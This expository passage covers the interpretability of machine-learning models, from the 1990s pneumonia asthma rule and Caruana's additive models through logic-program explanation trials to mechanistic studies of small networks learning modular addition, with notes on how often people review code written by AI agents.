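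Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects, and 61% of them had no recorded review, though someone may have read these changes without leaving a comment. Other agents wrote most of the comments that were left.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the open repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for changes that did was typically around 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of very active people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the review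 rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of the difference probably comes from an old habit.

Some programmers think human review is now the obstacle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others want a person to be accountable at every step. Removing human review is easier to defend if automated tests are thorough, since a reviewer who skims 500 lines doesn't learn much either. But the Dalmellington bug remained in Horizon for five years despite tests, automatic reports and a great many people checking the system's output.

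Review figures show at most that someone looked at the code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, describes a randomised experiment that tested what programmers learn. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

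The study came from Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result. It was small and looked at people learning something new in about an hour, so it doesn't show how well an experienced team understands a system it has directed AI to build over a year. Participants who handed the whole task to the assistant tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had produced, did much better. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the better scores may partly reflect who was more curious to begin with.

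## Pneumonia risk and what a readable learned model revealed

People can read some learned programs as easily as hand-written ones, because a programmer can restrict the form of what the computer learns. A learned program restricted to if-then rules looks much like MYCIN, except that its rules and their numbers come from records of past cases. In the 1990s a group centred on Pittsburgh built a program of this kind and several less readable ones to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The group included Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build MYCIN. They hoped to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and usually more comfortable.

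*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

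One method, logistic regression, has long been a standard tool in medical research. It adds up a weight for each finding, much as Graham's spam filter does for words. The rule learner produced sets of 90 to 427 rules. One rule predicted that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 would survive. The neural network had about 600 weights.

Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The error rates of the eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other across the whole range that Cooper and colleagues examined. The network did well, but so did logistic regression. They calculated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other models would take at least 27,000 patients, and in some comparisons more than two million.

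### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The rule learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural networks as a graduate student, made this rule well known two decades later, when he and his colleagues described the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). The original group's papers of 1995 and 1997 do not mention the rule, but Caruana and his colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a new model on data from the 14,199 patients.

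The rule matched the data because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the program was meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed. If a doctor had sent asthma patients home on its advice, those patients would have missed the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

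The group knew of the general danger. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that all their patients had been in hospital, so using any model meant assuming that patients who did very well there would do as well at home. The 1997 paper repeats the assumption and explains that the ideal experiment, sending patients home or to hospital at random, would be unethical. Neither warning identifies the patients for whom the assumption fails, but anyone who read the asthma rule and knew how hospitals treat asthma could identify some of them.

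The rule was easy to delete once somebody had noticed it. Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern as a negative weight, which a person could change to zero or to a positive number. The neural network had almost certainly learned it too, and the group knew ways to correct that, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried about what else the network might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received especially vigorous treatment, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. Nobody could find out by inspecting the weights, so the group decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

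Caruana and colleagues present this as a real sacrifice. They report that, on a second set of patients, the network had achieved an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome as riskier than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The two figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), but the paper's other results make the sacrifice in accuracy look smaller. Logistic regression scored 0.829 after training on 800 patients and 0.828 after 1,200, then fell to 0.774 with all 1,601. More data should not make a model that much worse, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the method of selecting variables may have caused the drop. The rule learner scored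 0.851 and the network 0.863, a difference small enough to be chance.

The 2005 paper also argues that small gains in accuracy are very valuable. Doctors had admitted 406 of the 686 test patients, but only 292 would have been admitted based on the network's predictions. The paper estimates that a similar reduction across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. But this compares the network with the doctors, and the readable rules might have saved nearly as much. The estimate also assumes that patients with a low predicted risk would do well at home, which the asthma rule had given reason to doubt. Of the 394 patients who would have been sent home based on the network's predictions, 132 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done without that care.

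### Reading and editing one curve

The new model of 2015 was a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. It calculates a patient's risk as a sum:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that converts one finding, such as age, into a risk score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of findings, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. In logistic regression every fⱼ has to be a straight line, but here the training data determine its shape. The training program fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that account for the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all.

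A doctor can read the age curve without knowing how the program fitted it. The score is about −0.27 for anyone under 50, reaches zero at around 70 and rises to +0.35 at 86. A given age contributes the same amount whatever else is wrong with the patient, except for the effect of the few terms that pair age with another variable.

The model had an AUC of 0.857. Logistic regression scored 0.843, while random forests and boosted trees, which both combine large numbers of decision trees, scored 0.846 and 0.849. The comparison leaves out the neural network of the 1990s, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, reports that the additive model performed as well as the best of the old networks.

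Suppose a 40-year-old with asthma arrives with pneumonia. The baseline and the age score in the table below come from the 2015 paper, and the other two scores are invented.

| Term | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 40 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| All other findings | −0.90 |
| Total | −3.67 |

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability of death, here 2.5%. If the doctor deletes the asthma term, the total rises to −3.37 and the probability to 3.3%. A hospital that treated everyone below 3% at home would now admit this patient. A doctor who thinks asthma is dangerous could instead set the term to +0.30, which gives 4.4%.

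Deleting a term leaves the average risk score unchanged, because each term averages zero over the training patients. Choosing a replacement for the asthma term is harder. Hardly any of the asthma patients went without intensive treatment, so it is impossible to estimate from the data how many would have died without it. A redrawn term is in effect a hand-written rule inside a learned program, and people must choose its value by judgement, as they did with MYCIN's certainty factors. Removing asthma from the records and retraining would be a worse repair, because the new model could reproduce part of asthma's effect through related findings such as wheezing.

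The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed either pattern in the 1990s, although the group also had readable models then.

In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. He also said that many doctors never want to look at the model and would be happy with a red, yellow or green light. So somebody has to examine the model before the hospital uses it.

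### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a decision deeply affects someone's life, developers should use a readable model from the start instead of an opaque one with a second program to explain it.

She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data that come in columns with meaningful names. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed set of data varied by at most 1%. Readable results helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because they could find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again.

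Rudin objects to a common method of explanation, in which a developer fits a simple model to the outputs of an opaque one and presents the simple model as the reason for them. She argues that if the simple model matched the opaque one perfectly, nobody would need the opaque one. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

Even a close copy of a model may work differently inside. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race made a difference even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not appear to be linear. If its scores follow a curve with age and the copy can only fit a straight line,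 the copy may use race to correct some of the error, because race and age are correlated. COMPAS could then produce these results without using race.

According to Rudin, three short rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of the entries, nearly three in four COMPAS forms will contain an error. She thinks companies still have a reason to prefer the complicated version, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

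Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" goes too far if it covers all explanations. The proof that eight innocent words keep a message out of Graham's spam folder is exactly true of his filter and far shorter than the filter. Her objection doesn't apply to it because it describes one property of the program and isn't a substitute for the whole.

### Pictures, sentences and misleading columns

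An additive model needs columns that each mean something on their own. Curves for the brightness of each pixel in a photograph would be useless for recognizing a cat, because the cat can appear anywhere in the picture. Language raises a similar difficulty. Graham's filter sorts mail well by adding up a score for each word, but it would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same total.

Rudin grants that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has brought major gains in computer vision. She thinks developers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy, though she admits that readability is much harder to define there. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) casts doubt on whether a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model. Such a model seems easier to avoid when the input is a table of test results than when it is an X-ray. The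 pneumonia records included X-ray findings, such as a collapsed lung, but a person had already read the X-rays and recorded those findings.

Columns with clear names can also mislead. The database entered a zero for both normal heart rates and unrecorded ones, so the data contained no rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and 91% of patients had a zero. The additive model's curve for heart rate is flat across that range, and a doctor might take this as evidence that every rate in it is equally safe. The curve correctly shows what the model computes, but between 40 and 120 it provides no information about patients.

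The age curve has a small jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, but they acknowledge that the jump could come from other variables or from chance. It's easy to think of an explanation for a jump like this, but we can't use the model to check it.

A model's size can also make it hard to understand. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can trace one patient's score by looking at the largest terms, as the paper does for three patients, but is unlikely to read every term.

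### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Additive models still compare well with boosted trees, long a standard choice for data in tables. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that the explainable boosting machine, a later version of Caruana's model, is competitive with boosted trees on several widely used datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. Of these, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were the best at predicting quantities.

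However, boosted trees are no longer the strongest opaque competitor. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many tables, and it can make predictions from a new table of examples without further training. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, but that trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found an average accuracy of 88.8% for one such model and 86.2% for boosted trees on 24 datasets, though the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 5 points.

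If additive models roughly match boosted trees, choosing a readable model now lowers performance by perhaps two or three points on average. That is more than Rudin's argument suggests, but the estimate is rough because it combines studies that used different datasets. A hospital would have to measure the gap on its own patients.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a foundation model whose last step was replaced with an explicit weighted average of the outcomes in the training examples, to make the model more readable. It performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. With a model like this, a doctor could see which past patients a prediction rests on and how much each one counts. The rest of the network still determines which patients count as similar, and it is no easier to read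 than before. For a patient with asthma, the doctor might see a list of earlier asthma patients who survived pneumonia, but would still have to know that they had been in intensive care.

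## Learned logic programs tested on human readers

A learned model that its developers can read may still be no use to anyone else. Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules, much like MYCIN's, from facts and examples also written in logic. Researchers in the field have tested whether people get better at a task after studying what a program has learned about it.

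### Learning what a grandparent is

Suppose a program starts with four facts: Ann is a parent of Bob, Bob is a parent of Carla and Dev, and Carla is a parent of Eli. Somebody then gives it examples of a new relation. Ann is a grandparent of Carla and Dev, and Bob is a grandparent of Eli. Ann is not a grandparent of Bob, and Carla is not a grandparent of Ann.

The program looks for a rule that, combined with the facts, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of B" misses every positive example. "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of somebody" covers them all, but it covers both negative examples too. This rule works:

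grandparent(A, B) :- parent(A, C), parent(C, B)

It means that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C, and C is a parent of B.

People make the search manageable by restricting the form of the rules. They may supply a template, such as "P links A to B if Q links A to C and R links C to B", and the program fills in P, Q and R. Because this fixes so much in advance, a handful of examples can be enough. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) mentions a similar technique in Microsoft Excel, which uses the few examples a user is willing to type in to work out how to transform text.

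Some of these programs can also invent concepts. If the facts mentioned only mothers and fathers, the program would need four rules to define grandparents, one for each combination of mother and father. With an invented relation, p1, that holds when A is B's mother or A is B's father, it could define a grandparent as a p1 of a p1 and need only three rules. The difference grows with each further generation. But the name p1 doesn't describe the relation, so the reader has to recognise it as "parent".

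### Michie's three grades

A later survey with the same main title, *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2021), claims that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. The AI researcher Donald Michie had set a stricter standard in 1988. In his terms, a weak learner predicts better as it sees more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes an ultra-strong learner as one that teaches the result to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data.

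By these grades, the neural network in the pneumonia project was a weak learner and the rule learner a strong one. Nobody can award the third grade by inspecting the program, because it depends on the readers as well. Researchers measure it by subtraction:

effect of the explanation = average score of people who studied it − average score of people who studied only the examples

Both groups answer questions on cases they have not studied. If the result is negative, the explanation did harm.

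Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first trial of learned logic programs on human readers in 2018. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but when given a definition that an inductive logic program had learned, they could apply it to new cases.

Michie's test measures whether people can use an explanation, so a false but memorable one, such as the medical students' story about glucose, might pass. This is less of a worry when the explanation comes directly from the rules the program runs.

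### A game in which some explanations did harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) examines when a learned rule helps a reader and when it gets in the way. It cites early programs that learned decision trees for chess endgames. Although the trees were symbolic, they were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

Their program learned to win noughts and crosses. It already had the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. In plain English, its rules for the player who moves first were:

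1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
3. To win in three moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it you can apply the second rule.

The second rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs.

Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the German schoolchildren in one trial were overwhelmed by the information. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding three territories on one island or three with the same resource. The winning combinations are the same, but the board looks quite different.

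The main trial recruited 90 people online. The analysis covered 58 who had middling scores on a first test, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone practised on nine positions by choosing between two moves and then learning which was correct. One group also saw illustrated explanations based on the rules, such as a note that a good move gave the player two pairs and the opponent none. Everyone then took a second test on rotated and flipped versions of the positions in the first.

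On positions that could be won in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without them (p = 0.028). The explanations made no difference on one-move positions and made people worse on three-move positions (p = 0.005). After correcting for having tested three kinds of position, only the harm remains significant. The third rule was just as correct as the second, and the explanations followed it.

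Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to describe the strategy behind particular moves. Nobody described a three-move win well, though the online participants had chosen the correct move in half of the 58 three-move cases they tried to describe. People could sometimes find the right move without being able to state the rule, much like the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules without being able to justify them.

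### How complex can a rule be before it stops helping?

Michie had suggested that people can understand a program only if it doesn't require too much memory or too much calculation. Ai and colleagues developed this idea into a "cognitive window" with two limits, one on learning a rule and one on using it.

The first limit treats a learner as someone searching through possible programs. If there are *m* templates and *p* basic concepts, and each rule has at most *j* conditions, the number of possible programs with *n* rules is about

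mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

The game had four templates, two basic concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions in a rule, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. Judging by their written answers, the online participants could manage about two rules, or roughly 1,000 possible programs. A small group of students managed about four, or a million. The full strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which gives 34 billion. On this account, people who study a strategy that large learn only part of it, which can be worse than learning none of it.

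The second limit concerns the effort of applying a rule, which the researchers estimate by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A noughts and crosses position counts as ten, and working out one move from it comes to 34. A rule should help only if following it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The first rule for the game fails this condition, because "complete a line" is what any player would try anyway. The second rule meets it, because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply.

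The window fits the results partly because the researchers took its limits of two and four rules from the same experiment that the limits were meant to explain. It is also doubtful that people given an explanation search through a million alternatives, since the explanation is supposed to make that search unnecessary. The formula therefore doesn't give a dependable maximum length for a rule. There is stronger evidence for the simpler finding that a correct rule can be too long to help.

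### Teaching the parts first

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether a long rule is easier to learn in pieces. They used merge sort, a standard sorting method whose main step is to merge two sorted rows into one. To do this, one compares the first items of the two rows, moves the smaller to a new row, repeats this until one row is empty, and then adds whatever is left. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, one merges neighbours into 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3, then merges the first two pairs into 2–4–5–6, and finally merges in 1–3.

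The learning program needed three rules to sort if it had first learned to merge, and five if it had not. The researchers expected people to benefit from learning to merge first too. They asked online participants with no programming background to arrange fruit by weight using a balance scale. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. In each group, only some participants saw explanations of merging, and none saw explanations of sorting.

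The score measured how closely a participant's order matched the correct one. For example, an order of six items with one badly out of place could score .657 out of 1. People who learned merging first sorted better, and participants rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem and combining the parts. Those who had also seen explanations of merging adapted their sorting strategies and performed better with them.

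The rules for merging were the same whichever task came first, so how much a reader gains from a rule depends on what they learn before and after it. A developer who measures only a program's length will miss this.

### Explanations written by language models

In these trials, experts had written templates by hand to turn the learned rules into English, as MYCIN's builders had done. This takes work for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) gave the job to language models in a system called LENS. An inductive logic program learned how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit. Two language models trained on code described its rules in plain English, another combined the descriptions into one explanation, and three models scored the results. The researchers chose the final explanations from the top quarter, after checking them for errors.

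The strategy is simply to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that separates them four and four yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no test can give. A test that separates one from the other seven yields about 0.54 bits. Participants chose the first test for 15 problems and were scored on how much information it gave compared with the best available test. Five problems were about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list, to see whether people could apply the strategy to different kinds of problems.

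The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also got explanations from LENS, and 42 got short ones written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three subjects.

The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Those given the experts' explanations did clearly better on circuits than those given no explanation or one from LENS. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the groups were small, so the result is tentative but worth testing in another trial.

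The language models judging the explanations had preferred LENS's to the handwritten templates used in the earlier trials. But they also gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation that a language model wrote without the learned rules, and which describes a method that fails on many circuits. High scores from such judges are poor evidence that an explanation is correct, let alone that people will learn from it.

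Ai and colleagues blame the length of the LENS explanations. The explanation of how to choose a test named four tools and set out five steps, some with several parts, although the strategy fits in one sentence. But at least one of the chosen explanations was also confusing. If several gates lie in a row between a battery and a bulb, and the bulb lights when someone supplies extra power at point C in the middle, the fault must lie before C. A reader following the explanation would look for the fault among "gates powered by C and other sources", although the gates before C get no power from C. The participants never saw the logic rules themselves, which may have been sound.

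### Readable models and unnoticed mistakes

The rules for the game and for sorting gave correct answers, so anyone who learned to do the task had also learned to predict the program. When a model makes mistakes, predicting its output is a different skill from doing the task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both skills in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

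Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that added up a contribution from each feature, a simpler relative of Caruana's additive model. Some had a version with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others could not. The predicted prices were the same in every case. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

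As expected, people who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed it no more closely than people given an eight-feature model they couldn't see, even though almost everyone would have done better on ordinary flats by copying the model exactly. The visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, which suggests that showing people more of a model can make it harder for them to understand.

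The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, which was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

The harm did not appear in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared for people who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the model's numbers had distracted people from the flat itself. The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to price flats, and an estate agent might have noticed three bathrooms without a warning. But it takes little effort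 to ask people for their own judgement first, and a hospital using a readable model could do this with its doctors.

The visible weights did help the researchers, who could see that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and used this to design flats that it would misprice. Like the developers who found the asthma rule, they were looking for a fault and had time to think about what each weight implied. The participants saw the same weight, but they had to notice for themselves that the flat was odd and realise that the model didn't account for its oddness.

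## A small network that learned modular addition

Caruana's risk curves and the learned logic programs were readable because people had restricted the form of what the computer could learn. An ordinary neural network has no such restriction, so people have to reverse engineer its method from the weights and from experiments on them.

The classic test case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. A programmer can write it in one line:

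answer = (a + b) mod n

Here a and b are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Nobody needs a neural network to calculate this, but researchers can check claims about the network far more thoroughly than they could for a model of pneumonia, because the right answers are known and a computer can run through every pair of inputs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do the sum for n = 113. Transformers are the type of network behind chatbots, but this one was tiny, with roughly 227,000 weights. It turns each input into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer then combines information from the two inputs, 512 units process the result, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers and picks the highest. It receives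 each input as one of 113 unrelated symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

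### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network first places the numbers evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/n (a full turn is 2π). To add b, it turns further by b's angle. A sum of n or more completes a full turn and lands at the angle of its remainder after division by n.

A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, and school trigonometry gives the cosine and sine of a sum:

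cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

To score a possible answer c, the network in effect turns back by c's angle and takes the cosine of what remains. The result is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise. It does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency f, each number sits f places further round than the one before it. Adding up the circles gives

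score of c = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n), summed over the frequencies f

Take n = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2.

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, would still score highest, but 1 and 3 would come close at 0.62 each. The other circles put those two numbers further from 2, so their scores from the different circles cancel. Extra circles matter more as n grows. For n = 113, a single frequency would give the nearest wrong answers 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a tiny error could change the result. The network in the 2023 paper used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they counted equally, the right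 answer would score 5 and the closest wrong answer about 2.6.

### The evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs ran from 0 to 112. The embedding contained sizable waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The formula above, with a separate weight for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (one for every combination of a, b and c).

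A good fit doesn't show that the network depends on the pattern, so the researchers also changed parts of the computation and measured the effect. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss (a measure of error that takes confidence into account) by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 units with simple wave formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

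Because Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could watch it develop. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network gradually built up the five frequencies, though its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The training program also pushed all weights towards zero, which eventually removed the memorised answers. Only then did accuracy on new pairs rise sharply. The sudden improvement therefore resulted from gradual changes, but the researchers had no way to predict when it would come.

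They wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier paper describes what goes into the 512 units and what comes out, but not how the units turn the inputs into the outputs.

### Does the method extend to shuffles?

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The ways of shuffling five cards are another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn one general method for all groups, which is to represent each operation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices together. The rotations used for modular addition would be a special case.

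Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and found that it worked differently. Suppose the network has to compute whether a card that starts in one place ends up in another after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves the card to some place *k*, and the card reaches its target only if the second shuffle moves the card in place *k* there. A unit in the network receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first shuffle, depending on *k*. From the second shuffle it receives the negative of the number for the place whose card moves to the target. The two numbers cancel only if the places match.

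When they match, the unit outputs zero. Units of this type also turn negative totals into zero, so the network needs a partner unit with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards. Other units track whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and these appeared in every network that Stander and colleagues trained.

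Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions and say that comparing it with the earlier one took extensive effort. Both teams had studied the same small networks on a problem mathematicians know very well. Stander's team concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to do such research and be confident of the result.

### The clock and the pizza

The next challenge came from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention layer was fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Both learned to add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues thought the ordinary network used its attention layer to carry out the multiplications in the trigonometric formulas, a method they called the clock. The fixed layer can only average the two inputs, not multiply them together.

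The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the straight line between them. Measured from the centre, the midpoint's angle is either half the angle of a + b or directly opposite. Doubling it gives the angle of a + b in both cases. The units can do the doubling fairly easily because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza because the midpoints fill the inside of the circle and each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

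In this method, each term of the score is also multiplied by |cos(πf(a − b)/n)|, the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint between a and b. On the frequency 1 circle in the earlier example, 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre. On the frequency 2 circle they are next to each other and the distance is 0.90, and on the third circle it is 0.62. The right answer therefore scores 1.75 instead of 3, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.22 instead of −0.5. If two numbers were exactly opposite, their midpoint would be the centre, and that circle would give no information about their sum.

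Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by cutting the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time. Its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, as expected if it used the pizza method. Overall, it got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the ordinary transformer got all of them right with three. When they isolated a circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the resulting scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

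Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, and found that networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the amount increased. But many of the networks they trained fitted neither description. By their strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

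### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. You can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the only number from 0 to 90 that matches both results.

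That works for 91 because it is 7 × 13, but not for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues say that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. In the table above, the highest scores for frequency 1 belong to 1, 2 and 3, those for frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and those for frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three groups.

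They also prove how many frequencies are enough, assuming that the network picks them at random and counts them equally. Let ρ be the required chance of success and δ the required lead over every wrong answer, as a fraction of the top score. Then *m* frequencies are enough if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

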